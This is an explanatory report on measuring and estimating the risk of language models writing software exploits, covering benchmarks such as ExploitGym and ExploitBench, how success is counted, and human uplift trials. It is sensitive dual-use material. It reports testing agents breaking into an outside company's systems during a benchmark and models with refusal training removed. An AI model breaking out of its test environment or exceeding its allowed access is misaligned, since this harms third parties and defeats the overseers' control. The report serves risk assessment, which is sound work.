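# Estimating the Risk from Language Models That Write Software Exploits

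## What is an exploit, and what is the risk being measured?

An exploit is code that uses one or more flaws in software or hardware to gain access or control that the system should refuse. Writing one against well-defended software has usually taken a skilled person weeks or months. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now do some of this work on their own. The companies that build these models measure this ability before deciding how to release them. Estimating the risk means trying to turn these test results into a figure for the harm that would follow if people had the model.

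Anthropic, the company behind Claude, faced that decision in April 2026. It had a new model, Mythos Preview, and gave it only to a selected group of technology and security companies, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons. A large test put a number on that skill the following month. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, gave models 898 known flaws from real software and two hours for each, and Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of them. GPT-5.5, a model that OpenAI had already released to the public, managed 120. (Both ran with their safeguards switched off, so the public version of GPT-5.5 would presumably have refused at least some of the work.)

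One company held its model back and the other did not, and we can't tell from the two scores which was right. A success rate of 17% could be very dangerous or barely matter, depending on who gets the model, what they could already do, and what they would do with the exploits. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), likewise argue that with tests of this kind it is hard to tell whether a weak score means a model is safe, or whether a strong one means it is too risky.

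### Flaws, exploits and patches

One well-known case, which Halstead and Righetti describe at length, illustrates most of the vocabulary. In 2012 or earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote an exploit called EternalBlue. It took advantage of vulnerabilities in a Windows file-sharing protocol, meaning flaws that an attacker can use to break a system's security. (NIST, the US standards institute, lists broader definitions that include weak procedures and internal controls, but the tests discussed here concern code.) EternalBlue let an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine over the network, with the highest Windows privileges and without the owner clicking on anything.

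The payload, which is separate from the exploit, is the part of an attack that produces the effect the attacker wants. The NSA used the EternalBlue exploit for spying. A group of hackers stole it some time before 2017 and leaked it publicly in April of that year. North Korea then built it into WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) whose payload encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. The same exploit led to very different harm in the two cases, which is one reason not to infer harm from the number of exploits.

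EternalBlue was a zero-day exploit for at least five years, meaning that it used a vulnerability the vendor, Microsoft, did not know about. A zero-day by definition has no patch, which is a software update that fixes a vulnerability. When the NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017, the vulnerability became an n-day, one that the vendor has known about for some number of days. Microsoft released the patch on 14 March. WannaCry began to spread 59 days later, on 12 May, when many computer owners had still not installed the patch.

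That delay is why old flaws matter so much. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days, flaws that are already public and patched. They think n-days may in some ways be the more dangerous kind, because the patch shows an attacker where to look. The only remaining obstacle to mass attacks is then the time it takes to write a working exploit. A model that cuts this time from weeks to hours could do damage without discovering any new flaws.

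A proof of concept is code showing that a vulnerability can be reached or triggered, typically by making the program crash. People in the field sometimes use the term for finished exploits too, which causes confusion because the two can be very different. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes an attacker's progress in four steps: getting the faulty line of code to run, crashing the program, reading and writing parts of its memory, and running code of the attacker's choosing. Each step takes different skills. Older tests often counted a crash as success, so they didn't distinguish between models that differ greatly in what they could do for an attacker.

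A crash can still do harm. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets a stranger repeatedly crash a machine over the network. This doesn't give them control of the machine, but Carlini and colleagues note that such attacks could bring down corporate networks.

Exploits also differ in what they let an attacker do. Remote code execution means running code on a machine without physical access to it. Local privilege escalation turns a limited account into a powerful one, so the attacker must already have access to the machine. A sandbox escape breaks out of a restricted environment, such as the one in which a browser runs a web page's code. Attackers often need to combine several of these in an exploit chain, where each step makes the next one possible. Modern operating systems are designed to make chains necessary. Linux, for example,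 places its core, the kernel, at a random position in memory. An attacker who can overwrite memory then needs a second flaw that leaks the kernel's position to know what they are overwriting, and neither flaw is much use without the other.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate tasks that require different skills. Finding one involves reading a lot of code and noticing flaws its programmers missed. To exploit it, an attacker has to work out how the program arranges its memory while it runs, then get past the defences one by one. Wang and colleagues point out that exploitation has remained difficult for human specialists through decades of research.

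A model can be good at finding flaws but rarely succeed in exploiting them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Comparing the two models only on their ability to find bugs would have badly underestimated the gap between them.

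Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely. But after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did write exploits that work if the attacker already has an account on the machine, and nearly a dozen of these chained two to four flaws.

Even an expert can't always tell from the source code whether a flaw can be exploited. In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a flaw that Anthropic's researchers might have dismissed after reading the code, since a standard defence ought to have blocked any attack on it. But the defence didn't cover that piece of code, and the model wrote an exploit. This is also the best argument for letting defenders write exploits, because they learn which flaws to fix first. It matters for risk estimates too, because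 the number of vulnerabilities a model finds, which is what the press tends to report, is a poor guide to the number it can exploit.

### Capability, uplift and risk

Risk here means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Halstead and Righetti give the simplest possible case: if an attack has a 20% chance of happening in a given year and would do $10 billion of damage, the expected damage for that year is 0.2 × $10 billion, or $2 billion. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written at the organisation SaferAI, split the probability in two, which is more useful when attacks are frequent:

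risk = how often somebody starts an attack × the chance that it succeeds × the harm if it does

An average like this is the same for a 20% chance of losing $10 billion and a certain loss of $2 billion, but most governments would not regard the two as equivalent. Murray and colleagues therefore want their models to support other kinds of claims too, such as the probability that yearly damage exceeds a given sum.

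An invented example shows the difference between four terms that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model solves most of the tasks in a test of exploit writing. This is its *capability*, a fact about the model alone. Suppose also that, out of a hundred moderately skilled hackers, five could write an exploit for some widely used program within three months without the model, and twenty-five could with it. That improvement is the *uplift*. If the chance of a major attack before anybody had the model was 20% a year and the damage $10 billion, as above, the *baseline risk* is $2 billion a year. If some of the newly able hackers are also willing to attack, and this raises the chance to 30%, the expected damage rises to $3 billion a year. The *marginal risk* of the model is the difference, $1 billion a year.

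In this example, five times as many people can write the exploit, but the risk has gone up by half. The two need not move together, since most people who could attack don't, and those who were already able to may have been the most determined. A model might have a very high score and no marginal risk if attackers already have something just as good. The marginal risk could in principle be negative, because defenders can use the same model to find and patch flaws first. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, though perhaps not in the short run.

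The baseline needs to be defined more carefully than it usually is. Halstead and Righetti define it as the damage to expect if AI improves no further, which includes whatever help attackers already get from existing models. This definition suits a company that is deciding about its next model. Murray and colleagues define the baseline as the risk with little or no use of AI, which suits someone who wants to know how language models have affected the world as a whole. Both definitions are reasonable, but marginal risks measured from different baselines can't be compared, and the difference between these two baselines grows every few months because models are improving quickly.

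### Who the attackers are

Uplift is always relative to a particular attacker. The usual scale for sorting attackers comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, on preventing the theft of AI models. The scale measures operational capacity from OC1 to OC5 and describes operations by the people, time and money behind them. The definitions below follow the text reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The actors and their numbers are from Halstead and Righetti, who sort each actor by the most demanding operation it can carry out.

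| Level | Comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Typical actors | Rough number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies | 100–1,000 |
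| OC4 | 100 people from several relevant professions | A year | $10 million | Leading cyber states such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | The US, China, Russia | About 5 |

The numbers of actors are based on a survey of about twenty respondents, and Halstead and Righetti call them uncertain. Each state also counts as one actor, however many hacking teams it runs. Even so, the differences between levels matter more than any single number. If a model let individual professionals (OC2) do what today takes a criminal group (OC3), the number of actors with that ability would grow by a factor of ten to a thousand, whereas giving the same help to a state at OC5 would not add any actors.

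RAND combines funding, skill, staff, access and infrastructure into a single scale, which it acknowledges is a simplification. A language model provides only some of what separates one row from the next. It supplies skill and partly replaces staff, but it doesn't supply the attack infrastructure that a criminal group has built up over years or the legal cover that a state gives its hackers. A hobbyist with a very good model is therefore still not equivalent to an OC3 group, except perhaps for attacks in which skill was the only thing missing. One of the main disputes in the field is whether any important attacks are of that kind.

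### From a score to a decision

Getting from a test score to a release decision takes four steps, and each needs an assumption that the test can't provide.

1. From score to uplift. Somebody has to assume that success on test tasks carries over to what a person with the model could achieve against a real target. In ExploitGym the model starts with an input that triggers the flaw, which a real attacker may not have. On the other hand, a real attacker has more than two hours.

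2. From uplift to attacks. This takes the number of people who would try, how often they would try and how often they would succeed. Murray and colleagues estimate the first two separately because a model can draw in new attackers as well as speed up the old ones. All three depend on motives, about which a test of exploit writing contains no information, and on what defenders do in the meantime. Halstead and Righetti's central calculation assumes that defenders gain nothing from the model, which keeps the sum manageable and probably makes the result too high.

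3. From attacks to losses. Here the assumptions are about how much damage a successful attack does and which kinds of damage count. Halstead and Righetti count economic costs only. They leave out political and military consequences, which for some attacks by states may have been the larger part.

4. From losses to a decision. An estimate of $1 billion a year does not settle whether $1 billion a year is acceptable. Halstead and Righetti decline to answer that question, and there is as yet little agreement on where the limit should lie.

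Developers have more than two options at the last step. Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic (2026), security teams can now apply for one of three tiers of access to its models, and existing Glasswing members move into one of those tiers. An open-weight release is the other extreme, because anyone can download the model and its developer can no longer control its use. Halstead and Righetti assume an open-weight release with no safeguards as their default. The way a model is released determines who has it, which changes the uplift and the number of attackers in the first two steps. A developer comparing ways to release a model therefore has to redo the whole calculation for each one.

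## What do tests of exploit writing measure?

Most published scores for exploit writing come from two tests released days apart in May 2026. ExploitGym, in which Mythos Preview wrote its 157 exploits, covers many kinds of software and records whether the model produced a working exploit. ExploitBench covers one heavily defended program and records how far the model got toward a working exploit. Both use real flaws that vendors have since patched, and the model doesn't have to find them. Most earlier tests were smaller (Cybench and BountyBench have 40 tasks each) or only required the model to crash the program.

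### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench around V8, the part of Chrome, Edge and several other browsers that runs the code on web pages. V8 has to run whatever code a page contains, including malicious code, so its developers have worked hard to secure it. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw in the test, which gives some idea of how hard these exploits are to write.

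For each of the 41 flaws, the model gets the source code of the vulnerable version, compiled copies from before and after the fix, a short description and the patch. It doesn't get a proof of concept, though many of the patches include a test that triggers the flaw. It then has 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one action, such as running a command. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of hours because some companies' models run on slower services.

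The test covers 16 capabilities in five tiers, with tier 1 at the top. The last three columns show on how many of the 41 flaws a model showed at least one of the tier's capabilities in any of three runs.

| Tier | What the model has to show | Capabilities | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | The vulnerable version crashes or misbehaves and the fixed one doesn't | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 |
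| 3 | It can find, forge, read or change objects inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | It can read or change memory outside the sandbox, or learn where things are there | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | It can redirect the program or run code of its own choosing | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

The sandbox between tiers 3 and 2 isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects. Lee and Brumley tested eight models that were publicly available at the time, and in the standard runs only GPT-5.5 escaped this sandbox, on two flaws. Mythos Preview escaped it on 21 and ran its own code on 18. Even reaching the top tier does not give an attacker control of the whole computer. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking over a single browser tab, and an attacker who wanted more would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox.

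A program does all the checking, with no human or language model as judge. For tier 4, it runs the same input on the vulnerable and fixed versions and compares the results. For the memory tiers, it hides a random number and checks whether the exploit can read it. To earn credit for running code, the exploit has to change the running program in a way that web page code cannot. The checker repeats the memory and code-execution checks three times with the memory rearranged, and the exploit has to pass every time. None of the 429 attempts that models submitted with a hard-coded memory address got credit.

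Lee and Brumley also ran a version with coaching, in which the program running the test reminds the model to submit what it has and urges it to continue if it stops early. With coaching, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws, two fewer than without it.

### ExploitGym

ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, contains 898 flaws: 520 from ordinary programs and libraries such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default it doesn't get the patch. In ExploitBench, by contrast, the model sees the patch but has to write the triggering input itself.

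The model has two hours and a single attempt at each flaw. It must submit a secret string that it can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. A second model then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the given flaw. The standard defences are off by default, including the random placement of programs in memory and the V8 sandbox that ExploitBench leaves on.

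Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, of which 107 were in ordinary programs, 38 in V8 and 12 in the kernel. GPT-5.5 exploited 120, of which 71 were in ordinary programs, 27 in V8 and 22 in the kernel. GPT-5.5 thus produced nearly twice as many exploits for the kernel, which Wang and colleagues regard as the hardest of the three targets. Someone worried mainly about attacks on Linux servers would rank GPT-5.5 above Mythos Preview. The models also succeeded on different flaws, with 91 exploited by both and 95 by only one, so an attacker with access to both models would have had 186 exploits.

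Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models available in February, solved 15. Anthropic's Firefox experiment showed at least as large a jump between the same two models, from 2 successes to 181. Seeing the jump in two such different tests is fairly good evidence that it is not a quirk of one set of tasks.

### What counts as a success

Small changes in the counting rule move these numbers a long way. Here are three ways to count the same two models on ExploitGym, with percentages of all 898 tasks:

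| Rule | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model got the secret by any route | 226 (25%) | 210 (23%) |
| It used the flaw it was supposed to use | 157 (17%) | 120 (13%) |
| It used that flaw with the standard defences on | 45 (5%) | 21 (2%) |

The first two rows differ because the models often exploited a flaw other than the one supplied. Usually they noticed a more useful flaw close to it. In rarer cases a model gave up on the supplied flaw and searched for another, sometimes by reading the source code. Wang and colleagues use the stricter count as their headline, which makes sense for comparing models on equal terms, or for a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is. An attacker can use any flaw that works, so the first row is more relevant to risk. But it may include exploits of flaws that a model simply remembered, because the test runs old versions of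 software.

The bottom row is a minimum because Wang and colleagues switched the defences on only for flaws that the model had already exploited without them. It is still the most informative of the three rows about attacks on well-maintained systems. The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. With the defences on, the five weaker models in the study had three successes in total.

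The strict count also depends on the judge. Two judges from different companies scored most of the models, but only a Claude model judged the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues checked 58 verdicts by hand and found two errors, both cases where the Claude judge had accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would belong in the row above, too few to change the result much. A more serious worry is that the model can compromise the test itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agents working on ExploitGym broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

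The rule for what counts as success matters even more on ExploitBench. If triggering the flaw were enough, Mythos Preview would have 37 successes and Opus 4.7, the best Claude model available to the public at the time, would have 24. If the exploit must run code, Mythos Preview has 18 and Opus 4.7 has none.

The Firefox figures follow yet another rule, because they count successful attempts and not flaws. The 181 successes could come from dozens of flaws or from a few easy ones that the model exploited over and over, and the two cases would mean very different things for the people defending Firefox. (SCONE-bench, a test on digital contracts that Cheng and colleagues also ran, avoids counting exploits altogether and adds up the simulated money stolen.)

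### How much of the score is chance

Cheng and colleagues give Mythos Preview's ExploitBench result as 21 of 41 flaws rather than 18 because they pool the runs with and without coaching. The model therefore had six runs at each flaw and needed to succeed in only one. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure whether the model can exploit a flaw at all, since attackers can also try more than once, but the pooled result is a poor guide to how often a single run succeeds.

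ExploitBench's 41 flaws are also a small sample. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, runs from about 36% to 66% for 21 of 41, compared with about 15% to 20% for ExploitGym's 157 of 898. These intervals cover only sampling error, and they assume that the flaws were picked at random from a larger pool of similar ones, which neither set was. The ExploitBench flaws come from a public tracker of V8 exploits, and there is no particular reason to expect the same rate for V8 flaws in general, let alone for other software. ExploitGym's score ranges from 5% to 25% depending on the counting rule, so sampling error is the smaller problem there.

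If all the flaws were equally hard and the runs were independent of each other, a result of 21 of 41 would put the success rate for a single run at about 11%, but the published results don't fit those assumptions. The 11% comes from setting the chance of at least one success in six runs, 1 − (1 − p)^6, equal to 21/41, where p is the probability that a single run succeeds.

If each run had an 11% chance of success, the model would solve only about 12% of the flaws that it solved at least once in three runs a second time or more. Lee and Brumley report that for the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview solved without coaching, the median was two successes in three runs. So between 28 and 44 of its 123 runs succeeded, or 23% to 36%, which is two to three times the rate from the formula.

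The overlap between the two versions of the test supports the same conclusion. Mythos Preview solved 18 flaws without coaching and 16 with it, but only 21 different flaws in total, so it solved 13 in both versions. If the flaws were equally hard and the runs independent, we would expect an overlap of about 7. Evidently some flaws are easy for this model and others are nearly impossible.

Even for a single flaw, the six runs are probably not independent. They all use the same model with nearly the same instructions, so if the model misreads a patch once, it may well misread it again. Three of the six also included coaching, which makes them a slightly different experiment from the other three.

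This matters when estimating what an attacker could do with more tries. Someone who trusted the 11% would expect another six runs to bring the total from 21 flaws to about 31. If this model can't solve most of the remaining flaws, the real gain would be much smaller.

### Newer scores

The results from May are already old. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new general-purpose model, had scored 100% on ExploitBench. The flaws are public, and people have written about how to exploit them, so the model might have learned some of the answers in training. OpenAI was worried enough about this to build a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. There Astra scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. (That would be 7.8 flaws out of 20, so the figure must be an average over several runs or include partial credit.)

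It is hard to say how much of the drop from 100% to 39% is due to memorization, since the newer flaws may also be harder and the scoring may differ. Lee and Brumley had already argued that a model can't pass by copying an old exploit with its memory addresses, because the checker keeps changing the memory layout. But they accept that models remember general techniques from their training, much as human specialists do. During the new test, Astra found two zero-days that nobody had supplied and used them in an exploit chain, so its 39% score is not a sign of a weak model. The old test also can't measure further improvement now that a model has scored 100%.

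OpenAI's ExploitGym scores have gone up too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, scored 48.5% in November, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%. noze gives 42.4% for Astra itself. Compared with Mythos Preview's 17% in May, GPT-6 Cyber's score looks like a near tripling in six months.

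Scores from different reports probably can't be compared directly. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of the tasks in Wang and colleagues' paper, but a month later Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gave it 25.95%, and gave its security version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, 39.5%. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) ranked GPT-5.6 Cyber above GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, yet in November GPT-5.6 Cyber's score was 32.1%, below the 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The measurement must have changed in between. OpenAI said in August that it had moved to a new implementation of the test for security reasons. Help Net Security's report doesn't give the time limit, the defences or the counting rule behind the November scores.

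The June figure for GPT-5.5 corresponds to 233 of 898 tasks, not far from the 210 that the model solved by any route in May. This weakly suggests that OpenAI dropped the requirement to use the supplied flaw, but longer runs would explain the higher figure just as well.

Comparisons within OpenAI's November results are more reliable, because the company presumably ran both of its security models in the same way. In those results, GPT-6 Cyber solved about 50% more tasks than GPT-5.6 Cyber. Other tests also show large gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while OpenAI's previous general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited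 166 with the same testing system. In May, no model had exploited more than 22 of ExploitGym's 193 kernel flaws. The flaws and conditions differ, so the exact ratio means little, but these results are strong evidence of progress even though the ExploitGym scores are messy.

### Where the tests are easier than an attack

Both tests give the model the flaw. This is fairly realistic for n-days in open-source software, because an attacker can read the patch and the source code, as the model does in ExploitBench. For zero-days, it removes a large part of the work, which is finding the flaw. The newest models can do more of that work themselves. Of the 948 kernel flaws that GPT-6 Cyber exploited, 588 were previously unknown, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. The tests also leave out a lot of the software that attackers care about. ExploitGym doesn't cover Windows, iOS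 or Android, and for much of that software an attacker would have no source code to read.

Defences are the only gap that the researchers have measured. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, started from a V8 bug that crashed only a special version for developers and produced a harmless error message on the normal version. With defences switched off, the model worked out how to use the bug to take full control of the program. It could no longer do so when Wang and colleagues switched the defences back on. A reader who saw only the first result would badly overestimate the danger to people using an up-to-date browser.

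The targets also have no security software looking for odd behaviour and no administrator to notice that a server keeps crashing. The model can fail without penalty. In ExploitGym it can reset the target to a clean state, and in ExploitBench it can submit as many attempts as its turns allow. A real attacker who fails may crash the machine, alert its owner and perhaps give away a valuable zero-day. Cheng and colleagues point out that attackers may get only one try, so an exploit that works half the time is worth much less than one that nearly always works.

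ExploitBench tests reliability to some extent, since an exploit has to pass three times in a row. For one flaw, the public exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that almost never failed. Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had once discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complicated. But the model only had to attack one exact version of V8, which it could study for as long as it needed. An attacker often doesn't know which version the victim is running.

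Besides a reliable exploit, an attack needs a useful payload, a way past security software and a way to stay on the machine. ExploitBench grades none of these, so Lee and Brumley warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks.

### Where the tests are harder than an attack

Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are, starting with the two-hour limit in ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours each, Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its exploits, about 15, in the first half hour. Mythos Preview was still finding new ones well after two hours, with no clear sign of levelling off. A short limit therefore hides more of what the stronger model can do, which is a flaw in a safety test because stronger models pose more risk.

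The 300-turn limit in ExploitBench may not matter as much. Lee and Brumley found that failed runs stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left, which suggests that the weaker models got stuck for other reasons. But when OpenAI doubled the limit to 600 turns, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber narrowed, so the limit affects at least some comparisons between strong models.

A real attacker can also try again, or try a different model. Wang and colleagues' runs, including the six-hour ones, together solved 239 of the 898 tasks, or 27%. Some of the remaining flaws are probably impossible to exploit. The test includes them because nobody has a working exploit for every task or knows how many tasks can be solved. The maximum score is therefore probably below 898, so a model that scores 17% has solved more than 17% of the solvable tasks.

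Refusals can distort the results far more than any time limit. Companies train their models to decline requests for attack code and add filters on top. Wang and colleagues had the filters switched off, but GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks because of its training, and each of these counts as a failure. The effect can be very large for newer models. OpenAI gave its models a set of advanced security requests that included writing exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% with them off, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI built from the same model and trained to refuse less, completed 95%. ETV Bharat reports that on another test, RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra refused every task and GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. Astra scored zero because it refused, so its score doesn't show what someone could do with a copy that had lost its training to refuse.

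Even a model that doesn't refuse the task may perform below its ability. Testers try to get the most out of a model through methods such as better instructions, better tools and more time to think, which they call elicitation. The effects are large and hard to predict. Coaching in ExploitBench raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 from 13 to 22, but cut the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8, partly because more of Gemini's runs broke off with technical errors. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own programming tool, Codex, it ran its own code on one flaw, which no public model did in any other test.

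Opus 4.7's result on ExploitGym shows how poor elicitation can lower a score. The model solved only 7 tasks, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and Wang and colleagues saw from its records that it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and gave up. The newer model seems unlikely to be worse at writing exploits, and different instructions might have made it keep trying.

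It also matters who runs a test, because a company knows best how to get good work out of its own model. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic provided credits for using its models and took no part in the measurements, but Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude models and that Lee and Brumley then verified the results. Accounts of ExploitGym also differ. Wang and colleagues mention an extra file of instructions for Mythos Preview, while Cheng and colleagues say that every model had identical prompts. Neither discrepancy could plausibly explain a gap as wide as 157 to 15, but smaller differences between companies' models deserve some suspicion.

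Both tests measure a model working alone. Mythos Preview reached tier 3 on 35 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws and ran its own code on 18 in the standard runs. The other 17 are failures if only finished exploits count, but a specialist might complete some of them, as Wang and colleagues expect skilled attackers to do with partial exploits. A beginner would get no further than the model did. The same score may therefore understate what a strong team could do with the model and overstate what a hobbyist could do against a real target.

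## How much does a model add to what an attacker could already do?

Neither ExploitGym nor ExploitBench involves a human attacker, so their scores can't tell us the uplift. Measuring it takes two groups of similar people who attempt the same task. One group has the model and the other doesn't, and both get the same amount of time and the same ordinary tools, such as search engines, manuals and existing hacking software. The uplift in success is then

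uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

For the hundred hackers in the earlier example, the uplift is 20 percentage points, from 5% to 25%. This is also a fivefold increase, but ratios are less useful here because many novices have a success rate of zero without help, which makes any improvement infinite as a ratio. The figure also holds only for one kind of attacker, one task and one time limit, so a result for hobbyists with a free weekend is weak evidence about a criminal group with a year.

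People learn from their first attempt at a task, so the same person can't attempt it with and without a model on equal terms. Researchers therefore usually assign people at random to a group that has the model or a group that doesn't, as in a drug trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call such experiments human uplift studies and define them as measuring AI's effect on human performance relative to a status quo. The definition doesn't specify how much AI the status quo already includes.

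### Types of uplift

A model can save an attacker time as well as raise its success rate. Suppose a criminal group breaks into one in ten of the companies it attacks and spends a month on each attempt. With a model, it might succeed two times in ten, or it might still succeed one time in ten but need only a week per attempt. The time saved leads to more attacks only if the group uses it for attacking, and it may instead use it to negotiate with existing victims.

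A model can also increase the number of attacks by enabling new attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some malicious actors would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues more broadly that most steps of an attack used to need skilled people, and that replacing their labour with AI could produce far more attacks.

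Finally, the group might go after harder targets, such as a bank it would never have bothered with. This is easy to miss in the statistics, because its success rate could fall while the damage it does goes up. (Halstead and Righetti's estimate concerns an extreme version, in which many more people can write the most powerful exploits.)

A trial can measure success and speed, including on hard targets, but it can't measure how many more attacks people would launch, because that depends on decisions they make outside the laboratory.

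### RAND's trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, commissioned the study from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They included novices and people with more technical skill, but no expert attackers. Half of them had AI tools, and the rest had none. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

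The challenges formed three complete attack chains. On the easiest, the share of participants who finished was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant.

The models may have helped even though the difference was not statistically significant. RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation shows how wide they probably are. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that 38% of those with AI finished, compared with 20% of those without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 38 percentage points. That range includes both no uplift and a near tripling of the success rate.

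The result is clearer for the harder chains, which almost nobody finished even with AI. The uplift in finishing them must therefore be close to zero, at least for these models and these people in the eight hours they had. The models may still have helped people get further. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave them some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. A real beginner who would otherwise have given up on the first evening might get the same help and keep going for months.

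Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. The comparison also includes only people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, the finishers in the two groups differed in skill, so an individual novice might not become 2.2 times faster by using AI.

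Refusals also hindered the participants with AI. Half had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three times or more. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, so its estimate applies to those products but is too low for a copy without safeguards.

### Five months later

The models in the trial were out of date by the time RAND published these results in May 2026. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) described a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on the same challenges, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. An agent runs commands itself, whereas the people in the trial used chatbots and had to carry out the suggestions themselves. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful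 security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only to deal with processes that had hung.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what people with technical training could not do in 2025. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on new participants. The people running the agent were researchers who knew the challenges, and a novice might not notice that a process had hung or know what to do about it. One model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, so at least one of the fast, cheap runs didn't start from scratch.

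Even so, these problems cannot explain such a large change. On the harder chains, people using chatbots from August 2025 almost always failed, while agents available in April 2026 always succeeded. An uplift estimate based on the original trial would have been badly wrong by the time RAND published the trial.

### Other studies of people working with AI

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller but more efficient experiment on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers often need to do this before they can write an exploit. The 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two very different programs, with a language model's help on one of them, chosen at random. This tested every participant both with and without the model, and nobody saw the same problem twice.

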